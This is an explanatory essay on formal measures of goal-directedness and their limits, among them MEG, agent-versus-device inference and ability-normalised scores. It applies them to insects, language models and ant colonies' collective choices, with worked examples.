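Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs further assumptions, which observed behaviour cannot supply. For a bee, a biologist might assume that evolution has made it want what it needs to survive. They reject a similar assumption for humans, because human goals differ from what evolution selects for. The assumption is risky for other animals too, since the plankton that respond to light benefit from something other than the light.

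### The wasp in the trap

Morgan Rogers raises the same problem using a real insect. In the posts collected as *Goal-directedness via explanations*, he tries to define goal-directedness by how well goals explain behaviour. One of them, *Goal-directedness: imperfect reasoning, limited knowledge and inaccurate beliefs*, considers a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water. The goal of being in the trap fits the wasp's behaviour better than the goal of getting the sugar, which is what we would naturally say it wanted.

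Suppose a wasp on its way to some flowers passes a trap once, and enters it. It gets 10 units of sugar and then drowns. If it had flown on, it would have collected 30 units from the flowers. A wasp that wanted sugar and knew all this would have flown on, so the goal of being in the trap predicts the wasp's choice correctly and the goal of getting sugar does not.

A more lenient observer could measure the fraction of the available reward that the wasp obtained. It got 10 of a possible 30 units, so the sugar goal scores one third instead of zero. But if being in the trap is worth 1 and being anywhere else is worth 0, the wasp obtained all the available reward, so the trap goal still scores higher.

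Allowing for random mistakes does not help either. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often assume that an agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Such an agent sometimes picks the worse option but picks the better one more often. If most wasps enter the trap, an observer who makes this assumption will conclude that they value the trap more than the flowers. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this method gives wrong results when an agent repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake.

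Rogers solves this by giving the wasp a mistaken belief. Suppose it thinks it can leave the trap with probability *q* and then go on to the flowers. It expects 10 + 30*q* units from entering and 30 from flying on, so it expects more from entering if *q* is more than 2/3. A wasp that is certain it can leave expects 40 units from entering.

| Explanation | Predicted choice | Reward obtained, out of the best possible |
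|---|---|---|
| Wants sugar and knows the trap is fatal | Flowers | 10 out of 30 |
| Wants to be in the trap | Trap | 1 out of 1 |
| Wants sugar and is certain it can leave the trap | Trap | 40 out of 40, in the world as it believes it to be |

The sugar goal now fits perfectly, but so would many other goals if we could add whatever beliefs we liked. The displaced ant raised the same difficulty. An added belief is useful only if it leads to new predictions. A wasp that wants sugar should ignore an empty trap and try to get out of a baited one, whereas a wasp that wants to be trapped should enter either trap and stay there.

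Those tests would not rule out other explanations. A wasp that flies towards sweet smells, with no belief about leaving, would also ignore the empty trap. A wasp that struggles when wet might do so without any plan to reach the flowers.

### Four layers of explanation

Rogers generalises from the wasp by dividing an explanation into four layers. Each layer has a default that corresponds to perfect rationality. The observer can depart from a default, but this makes the explanation more complex.

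The **world model** describes how the world works. Rogers distinguishes the observer's own model (the base model) from the one the explanation assigns to the agent (the explainer model). The wasp has little or no chance of leaving the trap in the observer's model, but a good chance in the model assigned to the wasp.

The **goal** is a reward function, which the observer defines on the base model and then translates into the agent's model. Suppose nutritious berries are worth +2 and poisonous ones −100, but an animal can't tell them apart. To the animal they are one kind of berry, and if more than 1 in 51 is poisonous, their average value is negative and the animal will avoid them all. This looks like a mistake only to an observer who can tell the berries apart.

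**Knowledge** covers what the agent believes about the current state of the world, given its limited senses and attention. A wasp that does not know where the flowers are will take longer to find them. **Reasoning** covers how well the agent works out what to do. A wasp might be unable to judge whether it can carry a piece of food home, or might rely on a rule of thumb.

Rogers is most troubled by the reasoning layer. The formalism does not require a rule of thumb to have any connection with the goal. An observer could say that the wasp wants sugar, and then add a rule that describes exactly what the wasp does whether or not it gets any. The explanation would still include the goal, but the rule alone would account for the wasp's behaviour.

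This leads him to a four-part conjecture, that complexity in any one layer can absorb all of the misfit while the other three stay as simple as possible. For the wasp, the four parts would be:

- **World model:** the wasp wants sugar and reasons perfectly, but has an elaborate false picture of how the world works, in which everything it does is the best way to get sugar.
- **Goal:** the wasp understands the world and reasons perfectly, but wants to do precisely what it does.
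- **Knowledge:** the wasp wants sugar and understands how the world works, but is wrong about its current situation in whatever way its behaviour requires.
- **Reasoning:** the wasp wants sugar and knows everything relevant, but makes exactly the errors that produce its behaviour.

Only the goal part has a general proof, which Rogers credits to Shah. Rogers writes that Armstrong's argument "more or less" demonstrates the reasoning part, and says the other two parts are not yet precise enough to prove. Merging all states of the world into one, for example, would make any behaviour fit, but the conjecture requires explanations that predict well, and this one would be useless for prediction.

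The knowledge part looks doubtful if we take it literally. Suppose drinking gives a wasp more reward than not drinking in every possible situation, and never reduces its later reward. A wasp that reasons perfectly will drink no matter what situation it thinks it is in. If a real wasp refuses, a mistake about its current situation can't explain the refusal, and the observer has to change one of the other layers. The world-model part avoids this objection because it allows the wasp to be wrong about what drinking does.

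Rogers also expects each layer to need about the same amount of complexity to account for the misfit, but he has not shown this. If he is right, an observer cannot use simplicity to decide which layer to blame for a wasp's death. He concludes that judging explanations one at a time cannot measure goal-directedness, and that a numerical measure should compare whole classes of explanations while controlling for their complexity.

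An experimenter can also test a layer directly. If a wasp enters the trap because it expects to get out, being caught and then released should make it less willing to enter again, even if it likes sugar as much as before. If it keeps going in, either it can't learn from the experience or it never had any expectation about leaving.

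## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Rogers wanted a measure that compares whole classes of explanations. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had already proposed one in *Agents and Devices*. They calculate the probability that a system is an "agent", described by the goal it pursues, rather than a "device", described by its response to each input. Later researchers have measured how much better a goal predicts behaviour than guessing does, and how fully a system uses its abilities. Others have worked out which beliefs and goals an observer may attribute to a system. These methods can give conflicting results for the same animal.

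### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues start from a record of what a system sensed and did at each step. The observer also needs a model of the surroundings, a list of possible goals and a list of possible devices. For every item on each list, the observer calculates how probable the recorded actions would be. The weighted average for the goals is *M*g, and the one for the devices is *M*d. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

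P(agent | record) = *M*g / (*M*g + *M*d).

An agent can make mistakes, so the observer assumes it takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − *ε* and some other action with probability *ε*. The observer then averages over all values of *ε* from 0 to 1. Averaging over the lists also limits overfitting, because a goal that happens to match one record perfectly is only one item among many.

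The test case was a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The devices chose each move based on the last move and whatever was in the next square. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles, or turned each time it met a wall, it was almost certainly a device.

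Another path took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The odds in favour of an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1, much higher than for the direct path to the magenta balloon. The odds therefore measure the strength of the evidence, which can build up over a long path even if it is inefficient.

A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps had a 92% probability of being a device. But neither class described it well, and a rule giving each direction a probability of one quarter would have predicted its moves better than either class's average. The method has to divide all the probability between agents and devices, even when both describe the system poorly.

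The result also depends on what the observer puts on the lists. One path led towards the magenta balloon and then turned back to the green one. A device explained this path better than an agent with a fixed goal did, but an agent that could switch goals explained it far better than a device. A foraging ant, which heads for food and then for home, could look like a device to an observer who allowed it only one goal.

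To avoid choosing the lists by hand, Orseau and colleagues consider including every device a computer could simulate and giving shorter programs more weight. But one short program can work out the best actions for any goal. An observer can therefore redescribe any agent as a device by adding a fixed amount to the program's length, which limits how strongly the evidence can ever favour an agent. Penalising slow programs weakens this limit, but then everything may look like an agent, so they suggest penalising goals as well. They did not test these versions, and they call the resulting probability subjective.

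### How much better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces **maximum entropy goal-directedness** (MEG), which compares a goal with random guessing rather than with a list of devices. The observer supplies a causal model of the situation, chooses the decision to explain, and proposes a utility function.

A goal does not predict behaviour until we also know how successfully the animal pursues it. For each achievable level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that reaches it, which avoids assuming anything else about the animal. They then choose whichever of these policies, *q*, best predicts the animal's actions. For one decision among *n* actions,

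MEG = max over *q* of the average of [ln *q*(action | situation) − ln(1/*n*)].

The average is over the actions the animal actually takes, and the score for several decisions is the sum of their scores. Scores are in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms.

Suppose a fly has to turn left or right at a fork. On each trial, an experimenter picks a side at random and releases an odour there, and the fly turns towards it 80% of the time. If the utility is +1 for reaching the odour and −1 for missing it, the best-predicting policy also turns towards the odour with probability 0.8. So

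MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats.

A fly that always chose correctly would score 0.69, the maximum with two options. MacDermott and colleagues get the same two figures for a mouse choosing whether to approach cheese. As with the bee's two feeders, the correct side has to vary, or a fly that always turned left could also score 0.69.

MEG stays the same if we double every reward, and it is zero if the animal's actions can't affect the utility. Its maximum grows with the number of decisions, so it could be as high as 6.9 for ten turns at the fork. This makes it risky to compare MEG scores between animals doing different tasks.

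Another of their theorems limits how well MEG can identify an insect's goal. Suppose the fly's turn affects whether it gets sugar only by taking it to the odour. If we allow any utility function over each outcome, the fly's MEG for reaching the odour must be at least as high as its MEG for getting sugar, so the measure cannot show that the fly is pursuing the sugar and not just the odour.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. As they raised the rate at which the agent departed from its best policy from 10% to 90%, its MEG score for the intended goal fell from 2.4 to almost zero.

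They also made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four. An optimal agent's score fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. They say the score fell overall because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. When they used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal of just those squares predicted its path well.

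MEG has limits that matter for insects. To calculate it, the observer has to know what would have happened if the animal had acted differently, so recordings of its behaviour are not enough. The score also depends on the chosen outcome. Any animal that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing its own movements, as in Shah's construction. An animal could also score close to zero because nobody measured the outcome it was pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

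### Performance compared with ability

The fly at the fork might choose wrongly because it doesn't care about the odour or because it can't always tell where the odour is. MEG gives 0.19 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures fail to separate goal-directedness from ability. They define it as a system's tendency to use the abilities it has to achieve a given goal:

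GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance).

A fly that turns the right way 80% of the time scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75 if random turning is right 50% of the time and the fly's senses allow it to be right at most 90% of the time. If its senses allowed only 80%, the same behaviour would score 1.

Differences in ability explain only part of the gap between 0.75 and MEG's 0.19 out of 0.69, or 28%. If the fly had perfect senses but made the same turns, it would still score 0.6 on Everitt and colleagues' measure. The rest of the gap arises because the two measures use different scales. Everitt and colleagues' measure rises evenly with the number of correct turns, whereas MEG rises with how predictable the turns are. Going from 50% to 60% correct adds only 0.02 nats to MEG, while going from 90% to 100% adds 0.33.

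The measures differ even more for a fly that reliably turns the wrong way:

| Turns towards the odour | MEG | MEG with a sign | GD, if senses allow 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 | −0.19 | −0.75 |
| 0% | 0.69 | −0.69 | −1.25 |

MacDermott and colleagues use the unsigned version of MEG, so a fly that avoids the odour 80% of the time gets the same score as one that approaches it 80% of the time. They reason that neither result is likely to be an accident, but mention that a signed version would multiply the score by −1 when performance is worse than random. On Everitt and colleagues' measure, a negative score means worse-than-random performance, and a score above 1 means the experimenter has misjudged the system's abilities.

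The method of Orseau and colleagues can also treat the two flies alike. Suppose a fly makes 100 choices, 50 with the odour on each side, and gets 40 of each 50 right. If the only goal on the list is reaching the odour, and devices can respond differently to odours on the left and right, their formulas give an 84% probability of an agent. They would also give 84% for a fly that got 40 of each 50 *wrong*, because swapping right and wrong choices doesn't change the formula when there are only two options. The agent is favoured because it has one error rate to fit, while the device has one for each side. If the only device on the list were "turn towards the odour, with occasional errors", the two descriptions would make identical predictions and the probability would be 50%.

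Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models in March and April 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks from a set of three to five, using an instrument with a random error of about 10%. It could measure each block any number of times. The researchers separately tested how accurately it could estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated 10,000 choices with errors of the same size as the model's to calculate how tall its towers would be if it used its full ability.

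Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block only once and built a poor tower, although it wrote that it should probably take more measurements. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

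Their results also show that goal-directedness can differ from performance. No model performed perfectly on a task that required planning and then building, but two still scored close to 1 for goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at building when it was the only task, but did no better than other models on the combined task.

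The approach requires a task that divides into parts, and it assumes that a system tries harder at a small part than at the whole. That assumption is a problem for the fly's 90%, which would have to come from a separate test of its sense of smell. If the fly was not hungry in that test either, the experimenter would underestimate its sense of smell and give it too high a score. Everitt and colleagues also measure only the pursuit of the goal they assign. They note that animals always trade off such a goal against background goals like saving energy, so a fly with a low score may be pursuing something else.

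### Which beliefs and goals fit

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes a method that produces a set of permissible descriptions of a system rather than a score. The method starts with the system's complete policy, including how it would respond to any sequence of inputs, then finds every **teleo-environment** in which that policy is optimal. A teleo-environment combines an imagined environment, which represents the system's beliefs, with a success signal, which represents its goal. The system does not see this signal. A policy is optimal if it maximises the probability that success happens at least once.

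The imagined environment does not have to match the real one. An observer can therefore model the displaced ant as having a false belief about where its nest is, as long as its run would be optimal if that belief were true.

In this framework, the beliefs attributed to an animal can also depend on its goal. Suppose an animal's goal is to succeed at least once in two moves. Its first move succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes it to place X, where action A would bring another success. Otherwise it enters place Y, where only action B brings success. It can't tell X from Y. If it chooses A, its probability of succeeding at least once stays at 0.9, because A helps only if the animal has already succeeded. Choosing B raises the probability to 1. An optimal animal therefore always chooses B, as if it were certain that it was in Y, although it is in X nine times out of ten. Its attributed belief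 must be updated as though the first move had failed, even when it succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this rule value-laden filtering.

Every system provably has at least one permissible description, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is impossible whatever the system does, every policy is optimal. A more useful description would make the system's policy the only optimal one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that such a description exists if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. For any deterministic policy, one such description uses an environment in which any departure from the policy makes success impossible.

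This rules out an obvious description of the fly that turns towards the odour 80% of the time, which is that it knows which side the odour is on and wants to reach it. Turning the other way 20% of the time would then not be optimal. An observer could instead treat the noisy signal from the fly's antennae as the input, and the fly might respond to that signal optimally and without randomness. The observer could also require only that the fly does as well as possible within its limits. For example, an animal with no memory that has to take the second of two identical turnings does best by turning at random, because if it always turns it takes the first, and if it never turns it misses both.

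McGregor and colleagues see their theorem as a challenge to attempts to tell agents from devices by their behaviour, since every deterministic system behaves optimally for some combination of beliefs and goals. This is a serious challenge, but it does not refute Orseau and colleagues, who never claimed that agents behave in ways no device could. On their grid, for example, running in circles is not a good way to reach any of the four balloons. The theorem does show that distinguishing agents from devices by their behaviour requires restricting or weighting the goals.

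The framework has no way to rank descriptions. McGregor and colleagues consider this a crucial gap, because Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They ran no experiments, but they suspect that studying the limits on what a system can compute or remember may lead to a solution.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. Most of their specific objections are to MEG.

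Several objections to maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) concern goals that the animal cannot affect. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. Critics conclude that the definition is too permissive, although MEG is zero in this case, the lowest possible score. They reply that every possible behaviour then scores zero, so all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. This is true, but it is reasonable if MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, because the maze provides none. The critics accept that a stone which "craves" cheese may also score zero for the same reason.

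They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG is zero here too if the model's only outcome is being swallowed. If the observer also includes how long this takes, one direction may be better than the other and the score can rise. They are right that, more generally, the answer depends on how the observer sets up the model.

Their complaint about granularity is stronger. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or relief from hunger. The fly at the fork might want vinegar odour, fruit or sugar. An experimenter can separate some of these goals by offering one without the others, but can always divide the remaining goal further. The theorem about sugar behind an odour shows that we cannot use MEG alone to tell a goal from a step that leads to it.

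They also imagine two mice that move at the same time, each responding to the other's decision. The arrows in the causal model then form a loop, which MEG's type of model does not allow. Models from game theory can handle such cases, but the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. We could remove the loop by dividing time into short steps and letting each mouse respond to the other's previous move, but the calculations would still be large.

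Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system would not reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its connection strengths, but it did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, since different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. But the failure of one method on small artificial networks is weak evidence about brains, and researchers have already found a goal angle in the fly's FC2 cells. That angle is only a direction, though, and Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that an animal's goal depends partly on what lies outside the animal.

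A measure can depend on the observer's choices and still be informative. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but everyone who measures it against the road gets the same answer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency is similarly relative to choices such as where a system ends and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. Once we fix the task, the actions and the outcome, the fly's MEG is 0.19 whoever calculates it. If silencing some neurons lowered it to 0.02, the fly's accuracy would have fallen from 80% to 60%, which would be a real change in its behaviour.

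Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this reply. They want researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate, but they do not consider the measures fundamentally misguided. They would rather simulate agents in realistic environments and observe how goal-directed behaviour develops. They are right that a measure justified by predictive success cannot also reveal an inner goal.

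Evidence about an agent's inner states can help us choose a better model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) assesses behaviour relative to both the agent's internal beliefs and the true state of the world. These two assessments differ greatly for the displaced desert ant. If the only options are entering the nest and running off, and the ant always runs off, its signed MEG is −0.69 for the goal of entering the nest and +0.69 for the goal of reducing its home vector to zero.

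## Do the choices of insects and colonies fit one objective?

MEG and the other measures score an animal against one proposed goal at a time. We can also look at many of its choices and check whether any single ranking of the options would produce them all. Ross's view of insects as model economic agents depends on whether such a ranking exists.

### What a single objective requires

If an objective gives every option a fixed value and an animal always takes the option with the highest value, its choices must be transitive, like those of Ross's economic agent. Adding an option C to a choice between A and B might also make the animal switch from A to C, but it can't make the animal switch from A to B. Economists call this second requirement **independence of irrelevant alternatives**.

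An animal's choices vary from one trial to the next, so biologists test probabilistic versions of these rules. Suppose a bee picks A over B on 70% of trials and B over C on 80%. **Weak stochastic transitivity** requires it to pick A over C on at least 50% of trials, and **strong stochastic transitivity** requires at least 80%, the larger of the first two figures.

**Regularity** means that adding an option can't raise the share of choices that go to an existing one. If bees make 40% of their visits to A when only A and B are present, adding C can't raise that share to 50%. The **constant-ratio rule** is stricter and requires the ratio of visits to A and B to stay the same when C is added.

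Breaking the constant-ratio rule is weaker evidence against fixed values than breaking regularity. If flower C is almost identical to flower B, it may take visits only from B. The ratio of visits to flower A to visits to B then changes, even though no bee values either flower differently.

### Bees that fly home with room to spare

A honeybee carries nectar in a pouch called the crop, and often leaves for the hive with the crop only partly full, even when the flowers still hold plenty. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, tested two objectives that might explain this. If *G* is the energy in the nectar, *C* the energy the bee spends and *T* the length of the whole trip, including time in the hive, then

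rate = (*G* − *C*)/*T*

efficiency = (*G* − *C*)/*C*.

A bee maximises its rate if it collects as much net energy as it can per second, and its efficiency if it collects as much as it can per unit of energy spent.

In the model, nectar is heavy, so each flight between flowers takes more energy than the last. This is the only reason to leave before the crop is full. If carrying nectar took no extra energy, both objectives would favour a full crop, because every extra flower would spread the fixed time and energy of the journey over more nectar.

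The researchers trained marked bees to visit three artificial flowers 30 m from the hive. Each flower held one microlitre of sugar solution and was full again by the bee's next visit. A sliding cover controlled how long the bee had to fly before it could land on the next flower. Average flight times ranged from about 4 to 50 seconds across the 12 bees.

With 20 seconds between flowers and the bees' average values for everything else, the model gives these results, as percentages of the best a bee can achieve on each objective:

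| Flowers visited | Length of trip | Rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 581 seconds | 64% | 95% |
| 19 | 869 seconds | 81% | 100% |
| 35 | 1,381 seconds | 94% | 96% |
| 55 (full crop) | 2,021 seconds | 100% | 88% |

A bee maximising its rate should therefore fill its crop, while one maximising efficiency should leave after 19 flowers. When Schmid-Hempel and colleagues made a separate prediction for each bee, the efficiency model's predictions did not differ significantly from the real loads, but the rate model's predictions clearly did. The efficiency model still fitted better when they doubled or halved the assumed energy use.

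Across the 12 bees, the number of flowers visited rose by only about two-thirds of a flower for each extra flower predicted, and the predictions were less accurate for long flights. The table also shows that a bee loses less than 5% of its efficiency by stopping at 35 flowers instead of 19, so it has little to gain from being exact.

Maximising efficiency makes sense if bees lose the ability to fly before they run out of time to forage. A worker's ability to fly deteriorates with use, so energy spent on flying today reduces what it can collect later. If the bee in the example above can spend 10,000 joules in its life, it collects over 99,000 joules by leaving after 19 flowers and about 87,000 by filling its crop. Leaving after 19 flowers takes about 138 hours in total, compared with about 99 for filling the crop, so a hive with few workers and a long season does better when its bees leave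 early.

*Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* challenges the efficiency hypothesis, arguing that the weight a bee carries does not determine how much energy it uses. Among bees carrying the same weight, those feeding at a faster rate used more energy, which suggests that a motivational drive sets the energy spent on foraging. Josué Núñez had suggested another reason for part-filled crops, that a bee which returns sooner can exchange information about food with other workers. Efficiency may therefore not be why bees carry these loads, even though it predicts them well.

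### Preferences that run in a circle

Shafir (1994), in *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*, gave 15 bees choices between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of sugar water. Three of the bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. No set of fixed values for the flowers can produce this pattern, because A would have to be worth more than itself.

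A simple rule can produce circular choices. Suppose a bee chooses between pairs of flowers from a set of four, A to D, each 1 mm deeper than the last and holding one more microlitre of nectar. The bee takes the shallower flower unless the deeper one holds at least three microlitres more. It picks A over B, B over C and C over D, but it picks D over A because D holds three microlitres more. Shafir calls this kind of process comparative evaluation, in which a bee compares flowers one feature at a time and never gives a flower an overall value.

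Only three of the 15 bees completed the circle, and chance could produce about one. If a bee had no real preferences and its majority in each of the four pairs was random, it would complete this particular circle one time in 16. The other 12 bees' choices fit fixed values, but they fit comparative evaluation equally well, so they aren't evidence against it. Bateson (2002) notes that gray jays also violate both forms of transitivity, so the pattern is not unique to insects.

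Adding a third option can also change how animals choose between the original two. *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* (2002) reports this effect in both species. Discover Magazine's *Bees have irrational biases when choosing which flowers to feed on* describes a similar result in bumblebees. When researchers added a third flower with even less sugar or an even longer refill time, the intermediate flower became relatively more attractive.

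Feature-by-feature comparison can explain this as well. Suppose flower A has more sugar than flower B, but B refills faster, so each wins one comparison. If flower C is added, with the least sugar and a refill speed between those of A and B, then B beats C on both features, while A beats C only on sugar. B now has three wins to A's two, even though neither flower has changed.

### The locust's remembered hunger

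Locusts' choices violate a different assumption, that a food's value depends only on the food itself. Pompilio, Kacelnik and Behmer gave locusts peppermint-flavoured grass when they were hungry and lemon-flavoured grass when they were less hungry. According to *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006), the locusts later behaved as if peppermint were better. When the researchers swapped the flavours, the preference reversed, so the flavour itself was not responsible.

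The researchers call this **state-dependent valuation**. Suppose the benefit of an animal's energy reserves is their square root, so that each extra unit helps less. A locust that eats one food when hungry, going from 4 units to 9, gains √9 − √4 = 1. If it eats another food when less hungry, going from 16 to 21, it gets the same 5 units but gains only about 0.58. If it remembers the gain and not the amount, it will later choose the first food. It would do so even if the second had given it 7 units, because going from 16 to 23 adds only 0.80.

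*Testing cognitive models of decision-making* reports consistent results in starlings, pigeons, fish and grasshoppers. Such distantly related animals might share the rule because it usually works. An animal that meets all its foods at similar levels of hunger will rank them correctly and needs to remember only one number for each. The experiment removed that condition by pairing each flavour with a different level of hunger.

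This reply works well for locusts. Their remembered values still form a ranking, so their choices can be transitive even though they don't maximise the energy available now. The three bees are harder to defend because their choices fit no ranking.

Hunger may still explain some apparent inconsistencies. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik argue from work on starlings that animals tested with different sets of options may also differ in their internal state. For example, an animal that has wasted visits on a poor third option could be hungrier than one that has not, and may reasonably choose differently. An experimenter can check this by feeding both groups to the same level before the test. If the reversal remains, hunger does not explain it.

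A third option can also be informative. A poor flower might mean that the whole patch is running out of nectar, in which case an animal would do well to change its choice. But if every inconsistency can be explained by some benefit in the wild, the claim that animals pursue one objective cannot be tested, so the explanation has to predict when the inconsistency will disappear.

### How ants choose a branch

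An ant colony can choose between two routes to food without any ant comparing them. Foragers of many species lay chemical trails, and other ants tend to follow the stronger trail. This is **stigmergy**, which *From simple rules to quasi intentionality* (Sarosiek, 2025) describes as indirect coordination through traces left in the environment.

Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his co-workers developed a widely used model of such choices. If *L* earlier ants have crossed the left branch of a fork and *R* have crossed the right, the probability that the next ant goes left is

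*P* = (*k* + *L*)ⁿ / [(*k* + *L*)ⁿ + (*k* + *R*)ⁿ].

The constant *k* is the attraction of an unmarked branch, so a large *k* means many ants have to cross before the trail has much effect. The exponent *n* sets how sharply ants respond to a difference between the branches. With *k* = 20, *n* = 2 and counts of 40 and 10, *P* = 60²/(60² + 30²) = 0.8. With *n* = 1, *P* would be 0.67.

This is a local rule, since each ant responds only to the marks at the fork. What it does to the colony depends on how many ants have already crossed. In every row below, 60% of earlier ants went left:

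| Left | Right | Probability that the next ant goes left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 54% |
| 24 | 16 | 60% |
| 60 | 40 | 64% |
| 600 | 400 | 69% |

After ten crossings, the next ant is less likely to go left than its predecessors were, so a small lead tends to shrink. After 100 crossings, it is more likely to go left, so the lead tends to grow. A small lead starts tending to grow when the total number of crossings passes 2*k*/(*n* − 1), which is 40 here. With *n* = 1 there is no such point, so a lead never tends to grow.

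A shorter branch can gain the early lead because ants return along it sooner. Suppose ants take one minute to walk the short branch and two to walk the long one, and ten ants a minute enter each. Each ant marks its branch at the fork when it leaves and again when it returns by the same branch. After four minutes, 40 ants have left along each branch, but 20 have returned by the short one and none by the long one, so the short branch has 60 marks and the long one 40. If we ignore any shift in the ants' choices during those four minutes, the next ant takes the short branch with probability 0.64, and the lead will probably grow.

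### When the colony gets stuck

The same feedback can keep a colony on the worse branch. If 400 ants have crossed the long branch before a short one opens, the formula gives the next ant a probability of 20²/(20² + 420²), or about 1 in 440, of taking the short branch. This version of the formula ignores trail evaporation, but real colonies can also get stuck. *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* (Grüter, Schürch and colleagues, 2012) notes that in earlier laboratory experiments, colonies often failed to move their foragers to a better food source when conditions changed.

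If chance gives the long branch a large enough early lead, feedback will amplify that too. Two identical colonies could then settle on different branches, and the same colony could choose differently on different days, so knowing that a colony "prefers" the short branch would not be enough to predict its choice.

Grüter and colleagues found that crowding at a feeder discourages further ants in the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, so foragers divided themselves equally between feeders when conditions stayed constant. In experiments and simulations, the crowding effect kept colonies flexible despite strong recruitment to food.

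Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, showed that trail-like feedback can also make a colony break the rule about irrelevant options. In their model, a group chooses among several options, one slightly better than the rest, and commitment to each option decays over time. With more options, the group needed a larger flow of individuals to commit strongly to one.

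In the fork formula with *k* = 20 and *n* = 2, a small lead starts to grow after 40 crossings if there are two branches and after 60 if there are three. At 50 crossings, adding a third branch can therefore stop a colony from committing to the better of the first two. In one setting of Nicolis and colleagues' model with three options, only 36% of individuals chose the best, and 32% chose each of the others. With different feedback, a group can settle almost entirely on one option. No individual has to compare the options for any of this to happen, so a colony's inconsistency is not evidence that its members choose inconsistently.

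### Lone ants and whole colonies

Consistent choices by individual insects do not guarantee consistent choices by their colony, or vice versa. The clearest example comes from *Temnothorax* ants, which live in small cavities such as hollow acorns. When a nest is damaged, scouts inspect possible new ones. A scout that accepts a nest leads other ants to it one at a time. Once enough ants have gathered there, the scouts start carrying the rest of the colony to it.

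In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011), isolated ants and whole colonies chose between two good nests, with or without an unattractive third nest as a decoy. The isolated ants switched their preference depending on the decoy they had experienced, but the colonies kept the same preference whether or not there was a decoy.

A colony may achieve this because no scout has to assess all the nests. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model in which each ant accepts or rejects the nest it has found and never compares it with another. The model reproduces the choices of real colonies. Most scouts would reject a poor decoy, and its existence would make no difference to scouts that never visited it. A lone ant has to inspect the nests itself, so it can compare them.

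Nicolis and colleagues suggest a further reason. Leading nestmates one at a time produces weak feedback, roughly like *n* = 1 in the fork formula, so adding nests does not change which nest the colony favours. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, because the switch to carrying strengthens the feedback once enough ants have arrived.

In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) found that colonies did better than single ants on a difficult perceptual task but worse on an easy one. Pooling many scouts' judgements helps most when each judgement is unreliable.

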